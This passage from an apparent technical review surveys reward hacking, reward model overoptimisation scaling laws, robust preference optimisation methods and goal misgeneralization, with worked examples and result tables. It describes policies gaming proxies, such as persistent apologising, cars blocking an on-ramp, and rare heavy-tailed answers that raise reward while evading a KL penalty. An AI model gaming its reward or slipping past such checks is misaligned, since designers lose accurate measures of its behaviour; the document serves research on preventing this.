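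*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, likewise describes optimisation as concentrating on regions where the reward model's error is large and positive. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this in 2023. In the setting they studied, a policy trained on the fitted reward can fail even though that reward converges on the true one. Training on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

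The reward model errors that a policy exploits can be quite mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, its rewards went up, and the training run collapsed.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. To make this precise, they call two reward functions *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

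J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A change from π to π′ then raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower in true value (1 to 2). A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it uncleaned, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy but lower in true value.

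Even that proxy fails once the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom nine days in ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not avoid this result, though any finite set of policies allows some less trivial unhackable pairs.

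"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" suggests that learned rewards may be better used as aids to training than as specifications to optimise. It also describes its definition as conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if switching between any two policies can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even though a designer who stops optimising early may never reach those policies.

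### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the results get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and used them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

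They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured the distance moved as d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy to the optimised one. The gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with different values of α and β for each method and reward model. (This β has nothing to do with the noise in the Bradley-Terry formula.) Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising.

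For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to compute. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values invented for illustration, it gives:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Sampling more makes the chosen answer worse on average. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

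Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold-score curves turned down later. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so policy size mattered less than one might expect.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data, where learned rules such as "longer is better" no longer hold. On this account, over-optimisation is largely a failure under distribution shift. If the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on selecting answers whose noise happens to be high, but the gold score would never fall. Their gold model cannot be used to measure how far people's ratings differ from what people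 want, and that difference would add to the damage.

The proxy's score does not reveal growing regret under the true reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that when the proxy is the judge, best-of-n beats the original policy in n/(n + 1) of comparisons, or 99 percent with 99 samples. Meanwhile, the true regret of best-of-n can grow with the square root of n, multiplied by the reward model's error.

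Later experiments found the same shape in direct alignment methods, even though these train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model to over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

Aouad and colleagues modelled the effect of the amount of preference data, which the earlier formulas had left unexplained. In their model, the best attainable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on divergence. The limit should therefore rise with log M, by about 2.3 units for each tenfold increase in comparisons. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable improvement by only about a tenth.

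They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With noiseless labels the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score. With noisy labels it explained about 95 percent, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit slightly better. They have not yet tested the formula with human raters or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

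### What a penalty on divergence can bound

Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation by training the policy to maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of its KL divergence from a *reference policy*, often the model as it was before RLHF. They hope this will keep the policy where the reward model is accurate.

The penalty limits the damage when the reward model's errors on the reference policy's answers are normally distributed. If those errors have standard deviation σ, a policy within divergence K of the reference policy can raise the average error by at most σ√(2K). If the reference policy floods 1 percent of floors, K = 4.6 is enough for the robot to flood every floor, and the limit at that K is about 3σ. The same formula limits improvements in true reward when it is normally distributed, so a tight penalty also gives up some of the benefit.

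*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection disappears when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the reference policy writes answers that the proxy overrates by more than t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy is identical except that it writes such answers with probability 10/t. At t = 10,000, that is one answer in a thousand. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, while the divergence from the reference policy is about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02. At t = 1,000,000, the reward rises at least as much and the divergence drops to 0.0003.

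Unless the rare answers do enormous harm, the true reward hardly changes, because almost every answer is one the reference policy would have written. With normally distributed errors, the trick requires too large a divergence from the reference policy. If σ = 1, an error above 100 has a probability of around e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and making one answer in ten like that would require a divergence of about 500.

These policies exist in theory, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random text, text from a language model, and a search for inputs with extreme scores. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. Using the best input from the search 1 percent of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by about 0.02. They could not search every input,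 and they warn that rewards in other applications, such as trading profits, are often heavy-tailed.

Light-tailed errors are also not enough to keep true quality rising. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided it has no upper bound. True quality falls in Gao and colleagues' curves, so one of those conditions must have failed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it was independence. Suppose a reward model is exact about very good and very bad floors but noisy about middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but they are not independent of quality, and the floors with the highest scores will be middling ones whose errors raised their scores.

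In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

### Penalties on actions and penalties on visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose changing what the penalty measures. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the true objective in ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues', and a designer can use it to judge a particular trained policy.

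In one simulation, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But when the autonomous cars are optimised for average speed, they block a motorway on-ramp. This raises the average speed because traffic on the motorway flows freely, but the cars stuck behind them never get on and never finish their commutes.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

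true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Take r = 0.9 and a policy that spends all its time in a region that the base policy visits 1 percent of the time. Then χ² is 99, and the proxy has to improve by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement.

This penalty uses the chi-square divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities, instead of the usual KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of that ratio. For the policy that hid its errors in one answer in a thousand, the KL divergence was 0.02 and the chi-square divergence was about a million. The penalty also applies to the states a policy reaches, whereas RLHF penalises only its choice of action in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin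 at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

The experiments compared penalties in several simulated tasks, with five training runs for each setting. These are the median true rewards for the chi-square versions, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on state-action visits | Trained on true reward |
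|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalising visits did better in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. It recovered most of the possible improvement in glucose control and little of it in the pandemic task. A version that counted only states, not actions, did worse than the action penalty in the traffic task. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which designers would not have in practice. Their theorem gives a recommended strength, but it depends on r, which nobody can compute without the true reward.

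For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, visits and actions are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, the chi-square penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between KL runs. The distinction between visits and actions should matter more for language model agents that act over many steps, where reward hacking can build up gradually. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

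All of these penalties depend on the reference policy. The chi-square guarantee covers only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits, and it is relative to that policy, however bad that policy is. A robot whose reference policy comes from offices with bare floors will throw away the architects' cardboard models, and a stronger penalty will make that behaviour harder to change.

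## Hedging against errors in a learned objective

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has an agent treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. The robot that throws away the architects' cardboard models, for example, got its objective from offices that had none. If a designer had only such offices in mind, a reward that ignores the models is no evidence about whether she would want them kept.

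### A reward written before anyone thought of lava

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths and avoiding grass where it can. She never thinks of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. The robot scores a route ξ as w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts the cells of each terrain on the route and w gives the points per cell. Call Alice's written weights w̃ and her true weights w*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a given w̃ if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights in the training environment M:

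P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average terrain count of a robot that follows w̃ in M, and a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written. If the training environment has no lava, the robot can't cross any there whatever reward she writes, so the lava weight affects neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w). The robot learns something about grass and dirt but stays exactly as uncertain about lava as before. Z(w) usually can't be computed exactly. One shortcut is to pretend that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behaviour w̃ produces and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

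An example with invented numbers shows how the robot can use this uncertainty. The robot loses 1 point for each dirt cell it crosses. The direct route crosses 4 dirt cells and 3 lava cells, and the detour crosses 10 dirt cells. Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0, but the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely.

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst |
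|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −34 | −4 | 26 | −4 | −34 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises average reward across the candidates still drives into the lava, because this is the same as planning with their mean. It takes the detour only if it also plans cautiously, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case. The +10 column shows the drawback of this caution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to fixing this.

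Cautious planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a candidate reward does not change which behaviour it favours, but it can change which candidate looks worst. If the designers happen to describe the terrain so that one action always scores zero, the robot will choose that action unless another scores above zero under every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average behaviour in the training environment worked best. Regret avoids the problem because it is the difference between two returns under the same reward, so any constant cancels.

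The planner can choose the worst candidate reward function once per route or separately at every step. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both options. The stepwise version is more pessimistic because it can combine the worst features of different candidates, much like a rectangular set of transition models. It still did substantially better in preliminary tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suspect this is because they had only a sample of candidates, which is more likely to include one that is right about lava than one that is right about every terrain at once.

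### What happened in Lavaland

The main experiment used small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps had 5 percent lava. The measure was the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the two easier versions, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain. One tested whether it would avoid lava that the reward didn't account for. In the other, which imitated reward hacking, two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but in the test, one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the reward literally might head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

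The two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers using 1,000 samples of the familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and targets, and defined the reward on its output.

Inverse reward design reduced lava entries compared with taking the reward literally. It worked about as well with the raw numbers as with the ready-made indicators, but every method did much worse with the classifier, which had to assign lava to one of its existing categories and sometimes labeled it a target. A planner cannot easily avoid lava when its input no longer distinguishes lava from a target.

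These are toy maps with linear rewards, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no linear reward over those values would capture what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the written reward linear but lets the true one take any form over which Bayesian inference is feasible.

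### Doubting the labels

Many language model developers train on comparisons with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), one of the direct alignment methods that need no reward model. For answers A and B to one prompt, DPO defines a margin

m = β [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards A relative to the reference policy. When the label favours A, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). It keeps falling as m grows, so a single mistaken label can push the policy a long way.

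*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) protects only against errors in the labels. Its method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. An adversary may replace q with any p that satisfies (p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q), a chi-square set of radius ρ. The loss is linear in p, so the worst p is always at an end of the interval. The adversary therefore shifts q by √(ρq(1 − q)) against whichever answer the policy currently favours.

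With ρ = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the worst case for a policy that favours A is p = 0.805, and the best margin drops from 2.2 to 1.4. With q = 0.6, p can range from 0.445 to 0.755. Favouring either answer then loses in the worst case, so the best margin is zero and the policy keeps the reference policy's relative odds. But when q is 0 or 1, the interval has no width. If each pair has one human label, DPO-PRO is therefore identical to ordinary DPO unless developers soften the labels first.

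Kim and colleagues deliberately leave prompts and answers out of the set. They argue that developers can reduce uncertainty about those by collecting more data, but that annotators will remain inconsistent. An adversary who could also change the prompts might concentrate on ones that almost nobody writes. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), Kim and colleagues add that some instructions, such as "prioritize older individuals", are ambiguous to begin with.

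They tested the method by fine-tuning Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,000 comparisons. The reward model Eurus 7B supplied the "true" preferences, and they then mixed in flipped preferences at rates of 30 or 60 percent. The baselines were DPO and DrDPO, an earlier robust version. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which Eurus scored the new answer above the dataset's preferred answer.

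| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 |
| DrDPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 |

Both baselines beat DPO-PRO on this measure at 30 percent noise, although Kim and colleagues write that it wins at every noise level. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, DrDPO also beat DPO-PRO when no labels were flipped.

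The win at 60 percent comes from learning less from bad data. Flipping 60 percent of the labels reverses the majority preference, so a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.42 in the training data. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can raise 0.42 only to about 0.58, so the set does not contain the true preference. But it does contain 0.5, and the policy stays neutral on that pair while plain DPO learns the wrong preference.

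In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a simulated programme based on data from ARMMAN, a non-profit that sends preventive-care messages to mothers by phone. Health workers could make only a few live calls each week, and the reward function determined whom they called. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting policies. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 55.0 percent without flips to 45.0 percent with 30 percent flips, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3 to 63.9 percent. Robustness could explain why noise did DPO-PRO little harm, but hardly why its win rate nearly doubled, so these results may vary a lot from run to run.

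### Doubting the prompts and answers too

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, give the adversary more to work with. They build on REBEL, an algorithm that learns from how much better one answer is, where DPO learns only which answer won. For two answers sampled from the current policy π_t, the loss is

{ (1/η)[log(π(A)/π_t(A)) − log(π(B)/π_t(B))] − [r(A) − r(B)] }²

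If A scores 2 points higher than B and the step size η is 0.5, this update multiplies the odds of A against B by e, or about 2.7. The robust version minimises the worst average loss over a set of joint distributions of prompts, answer pairs and reward differences. With a Wasserstein set, this amounts to penalising losses that change sharply when the data change slightly. With a KL set, it gives high-loss samples more weight.

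Sahu and Wells prove that, with d features and n samples, the squared error in the learned parameters shrinks roughly as d/n, the same rate as without robustness. Earlier analyses of robust DPO proved only a slower rate of √(d/n). With 100 features and a million samples, the bound is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. The proof assumes linear rewards, a simple class of policies, and data that still distinguish all the features under every distribution in the set. The error is measured relative to the best robust policy for the chosen set, which may differ from what people want. Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier robust and non-robust methods on three alignment benchmarks, including on mixtures of preferences absent from training.

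The algorithm samples new answers in each round, so its set follows the policy. This helps with an important weakness of offline methods, which hedge around a fixed collection of answers. But a reward model usually still has to score the new answers, and the analysis assumes that errors in the observed reward differences average out to zero. If the reward model consistently overrates polished answers, that error does not average out, so the radius has to be large enough to cover it.

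### Hedging the reward by regret

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the reward itself vary. Their objective in full is

min over π of max over P in U_δ of { max over π′ of J_P(π′) − J_P(π) }

P is a distribution over reward functions, J_P(π) is the average reward of policy π under P, and π′ is the policy someone who knew P would have chosen. The set U_δ contains every P within Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward on each prompt.

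Two simplifications make this solvable. Only the mean of P affects J_P, so the adversary may as well choose a single altered reward. And if the policy can treat every prompt separately, so can the calculation. For one prompt, let answer i have learned reward r̂ᵢ and probability πᵢ, and let the adversary change the rewards by at most δ in total. The greatest regret is then

δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ

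The adversary does the most damage by using its whole budget to raise the score of one answer, a high-scoring one to which the policy gives too little probability. The best defence is to spread probability among the high scorers. Wang and colleagues compare the solution to filling a container with water. The level t is set so that the parts of the scores above it add up to δ. Each answer scoring above t, except the top one, gets probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ, and the top answer gets the rest. If the answers above that level trail the top one by more than δ in total, the level has to rise, and the top answer keeps more probability.

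Take three answers with learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. With δ = 1, the level is 0.4, because 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The policy picks the first answer 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. Its greatest regret is 0.48, compared with 0.8 for always picking the first. Maximising worst-case value over the same set gives different probabilities:

| Budget δ | Smallest worst regret | Best worst value |
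|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 1 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 2 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

The policy that maximizes worst-case value quickly becomes too cautious. At δ = 2, it picks the worst answer as often as the best, even though the learned reward may well have ranked them correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that if the ranking is correct, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy.

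When the reward model ranks the options wrongly, the worst-case-value policy can do better than the regret policy. The earlier reward model gives a flooded floor 1 and the best ordinary floor 0.9, when the flood deserves 0. If those are the only options and δ = 1, the regret policy floods 55 percent of floors and the worst-case-value policy floods 50 percent. Both are far better than a policy that trusts the reward model and floods every floor, but they still flood too many floors to be acceptable.

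A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the training algorithm samples a group of them and adds a bonus to those the adversary would probably raise. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from a public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. One reward model served as the proxy, and a larger one, which agreed with it on 85.7 percent of pairs, stood in for people. The table shows the highest improvement each method reached, as measured by the larger model and averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms that don't correct for reward error.

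| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with a softened bonus and a growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the whole bonus on one answer | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Hedging on worst-case value did worse than not hedging. The regret criterion's advantage also depended on the algorithm's details, since the simpler version scored below both standard methods. The experiment used a small model, and another network stood in for people.

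### Why an ensemble can be confidently wrong

The two ensemble methods in that table train several reward models instead of defining a set around one. The first averages their scores. The second also subtracts a penalty where the models disagree, on the theory that disagreement indicates unfamiliar input. This resembles inverse reward design, in which the robot avoids lava because its candidate rewards disagree about it.

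The methods differ in where their candidate rewards come from. Inverse reward design keeps every reward in its prior that fits the evidence, including some that penalise lava. Reward models trained on the same photographs, from similar starting points, may all learn that shine is good. If they do, they will all give a flood of polish full marks, and the penalty for disagreement will be close to zero where it is most needed.

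Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part, with standard deviation 0.4, and an independent part, with standard deviation 0.3. One model then has a typical error of 0.5. Averaging five models lowers it to 0.42, and adding more can never lower it below 0.4. Disagreement between the models reflects only the independent part, so it cannot reveal the larger, shared part. Wang and colleagues' ensembles did worse than plain PPO, but one experiment with one small policy cannot establish how much of that was due to shared errors.

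### Choosing the radius without knowing the error

Someone has to choose the radius in every method that uses one, and the right choice depends on the error, which nobody can measure. In DPO-PRO's UltraFeedback test, raising the radius ρ from 0.008 to 0.1 lowered the win rate by more than 5 points when no labels were flipped, but raised it by 2 points when 60 percent were flipped. A developer who doesn't know how noisy the labels are therefore can't tell whether a larger radius will help.

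Wang and colleagues make the budget grow as the policy moves away from its starting point π₀. They justify this with an inequality that holds for any λ > 0. If h is the absolute error of the reward model on an answer, then

average of h under π ≤ (1/λ) [KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of e^(λh) under π₀)]

The first term in the brackets can be measured during training, and Wang and colleagues treat the second as a constant. This assumption is reasonable if large errors are very rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues feared for some rewards, the second term can be so large that the bound is useless.

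The researchers set the starting budget in the experiment by comparing the proxy with the larger reward model on a pilot set of answers, and they also used a stronger reward model to tune the remaining settings. Developers who had such a model could train on it directly. Developers without one might have a small batch of careful human ratings, too few to train on but enough to estimate the error. They would need new ratings as the policy changed.

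### Groups of people who want different things

One more source of error is the mix of people behind the labels. *Group-robust* preference learning divides the data into groups, and minimises the worst weighted loss over a set of possible group shares ω:

min over θ of max over ω of Σ ω_g L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and L_g is its average loss on group g. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine this with two other sets, so that the adversary may also shift the prompts within each group and flip some of the labels. Each of the three sets has its own radius. If the adversary may flip a fraction ρ of labels, the best DPO margin is log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 at ρ = 0.1 and zero from ρ = 0.5 upwards. For prompts, the adversary makes small changes to the numerical vectors that represent the text.

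However, the pairs of candidate answers stay fixed, so neither this method nor DPO-PRO hedges against answers that the trained policy writes later and that no annotator has compared, such as large numbers of polished answers.

Jian and Yang tested their method on a dataset of emotional text. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, blended two reward functions to shift the preferences, and then made all three changes at once. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked a pair of answers correctly, on average and in the worst group. WDPO is an earlier method that uses a single Wasserstein set around the whole preference distribution.

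| Method | No shift: average / worst | All shifts: average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 / 77.78 | 82.60 / 76.40 |
| WDPO | 84.87 / 84.13 | 84.21 / 78.76 |
| Group set only | 84.90 / 77.27 | 82.06 / 76.11 |
| Prompt set only | 85.93 / 83.77 | 84.37 / 79.65 |
| Label set only | 85.64 / 78.28 | 83.24 / 76.11 |
| All three sets | 86.95 / 85.12 | 85.25 / 79.94 |

The full method did best, but the prompt set alone accounted for most of the gain. When only the preferences had shifted, the prompt set even beat the label set in the worst group, 83.03 to 79.99. This casts doubt on whether each set works by guarding against the shift it is named after. Small changes to the inputs during training may simply prevent overfitting. In a separate test, Jian and Yang flipped some of the training labels. A method designed for random flips did best on those, and theirs did best when an attacker flipped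 many of the clearest comparisons.

The "groups" in the main experiment were clusters of similar text, so the results are not about protecting a minority of people. Even with real groups, the set has to be wide before a minority affects the policy. In the earlier example, nine of ten raters want the floor cleared and one wants the cardboard models kept. Suppose the robot cannot tell which rater it is serving, and scores 1 if it satisfies that rater and 0 if it doesn't. It should then always clear the floor unless the group shares can move by more than 40 percentage points from 90 and 10 percent. Beyond that point, the best policy is to toss a coin, which fails every rater half the time.

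One objection to the whole approach is that an ambiguity set around a preference distribution suggests that there is one true preference and that the labels distort it. Kim and colleagues count human subjectivity as noise, along with irrational and inconsistent answers. DPO-PRO therefore treats a 60–40 split the same way whether everyone is unsure or 60 percent of people firmly want one thing and 40 percent firmly want another.

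Sahu and Wells accept that no single reward function can represent diverse preferences, but their method still trains one policy against one reward. Wang and colleagues' framework loses disagreement at its first simplification, because only the mean reward matters. If clearing the floor is worth 1 point to nine people and −9 to the tenth, the mean is 0, the same as if nobody cared, and a larger radius does not recover the difference.

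Defenders of robust methods can reply that a system serving many people has to compromise, and that protecting the worst-off group is a defensible way to do it. That is a fair reply when everyone has to live with the same decision, as in a shared office. Someone must still decide what counts as a group and how much a minority's loss should weigh, and no number of comparisons can settle that. But people often don't need the same decision. A robot that knows whose office it is cleaning can leave the architects' building models in place and clear the floor for everyone else. To do that, it needs labels that record who gave them, and widening the ambiguity set does not add that information.

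## Goal misgeneralization under a correct reward

The last two sections covered flawed rewards. An agent can also receive the correct reward at every step of training and still learn to pursue a different goal.

Suppose the designers train the cleaning robot in a hundred offices and give it one point for each mess it removes. Their sensors count the messes correctly, but the only mess in these offices is mud on the mat inside the front door. After training, the robot is put in an office where the mat is clean and somebody has spilled coffee in the kitchen. It steers neatly around the furniture to the front door and scrubs the clean mat. Removing the mess and scrubbing the mat earned the same points throughout training, so the reward did not favor learning the first goal over the second.

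This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. A robot that hacks a faulty reward by covering its camera gets a high score, whereas the robot at the front door scores nothing, and designers who were still counting messes would notice. An incompetent robot would also score nothing, but it would spin on the spot or get stuck behind a desk instead of competently pursuing another goal.

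*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in two ways, by losing its skills and by using them to pursue the wrong goal. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully, incurred repeated penalties and scored far worse than a random policy. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change course.

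### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations and a formal definition. They compare two explanations of a path τ that a policy takes. On one, the policy is an "agent" that pursues some reward function. On the other, it is a "device", a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over all the candidate rewards or rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its paths,

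p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a policy is an agent, using artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The probability was 0.9999 for a policy that walked straight to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and they concede that useful priors over objectives are hard to define.

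Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal. A model is capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a little extra training, would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

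The two definitions give different results for a robot whose camera cannot detect coffee on dark kitchen tiles. If the robot heads for the front door, this is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it receives no reward but moves toward an obvious destination. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because no quick tuning would enable the robot to clean the kitchen. Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because more varied training would not help a robot that needs a better camera. Both definitions concern only behaviour, so determining whether a network contains anything like a goal requires interpretability research.

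### Coins, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reliably reached it. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

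An agent on its way to the end of the level will sometimes hit a coin by accident. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it probably collected coins only by accident.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels. In Shah and colleagues' version, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Training an agent to find cheese in a maze took more variety. When Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner wherever they later put the cheese. When they scattered the cheese near the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large.

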